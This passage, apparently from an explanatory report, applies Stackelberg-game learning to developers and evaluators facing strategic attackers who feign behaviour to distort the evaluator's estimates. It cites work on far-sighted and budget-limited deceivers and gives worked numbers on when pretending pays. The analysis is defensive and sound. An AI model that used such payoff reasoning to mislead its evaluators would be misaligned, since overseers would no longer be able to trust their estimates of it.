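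The developer can also react slowly on purpose. Suppose each round is worth 10% less to the opportunist than the one before. If the evaluator watches for five rounds before settling on its odds, the opportunist loses 4.1 by pretending and later gains 9.8, measured in first-round values. If the evaluator watches for ten rounds, the opportunist loses 6.5 and gains only 5.8, so it does better by being honest. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) give a general method for learning from such far-sighted attackers, which reduces the problem to learning from short-sighted attackers using an algorithm that is robust to some misleading responses. A slow learner also takes longer to respond to real changes, such as a new type of attacker.

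Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how the harm grows with the amount of deception. In their game, which is not a security game, the leader sets an incentive, observes the follower's action with noise, and tries to estimate one number that describes the follower's type. The follower has a budget for deviating from its honest response. With no budget, the leader's best achievable regret grows as log *T*. A larger budget raises the regret roughly in proportion, until it grows as fast as *T*.

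They also found a case in which a little deception helped the leader, because its learning rule was biased and the follower's lies partly cancelled the bias. An evaluator could not count on this, but the main result suggests that developers should prioritize making fake accounts expensive. If the harm rises with the attacker's budget for deception, this protects a developer's estimates as well as its model.
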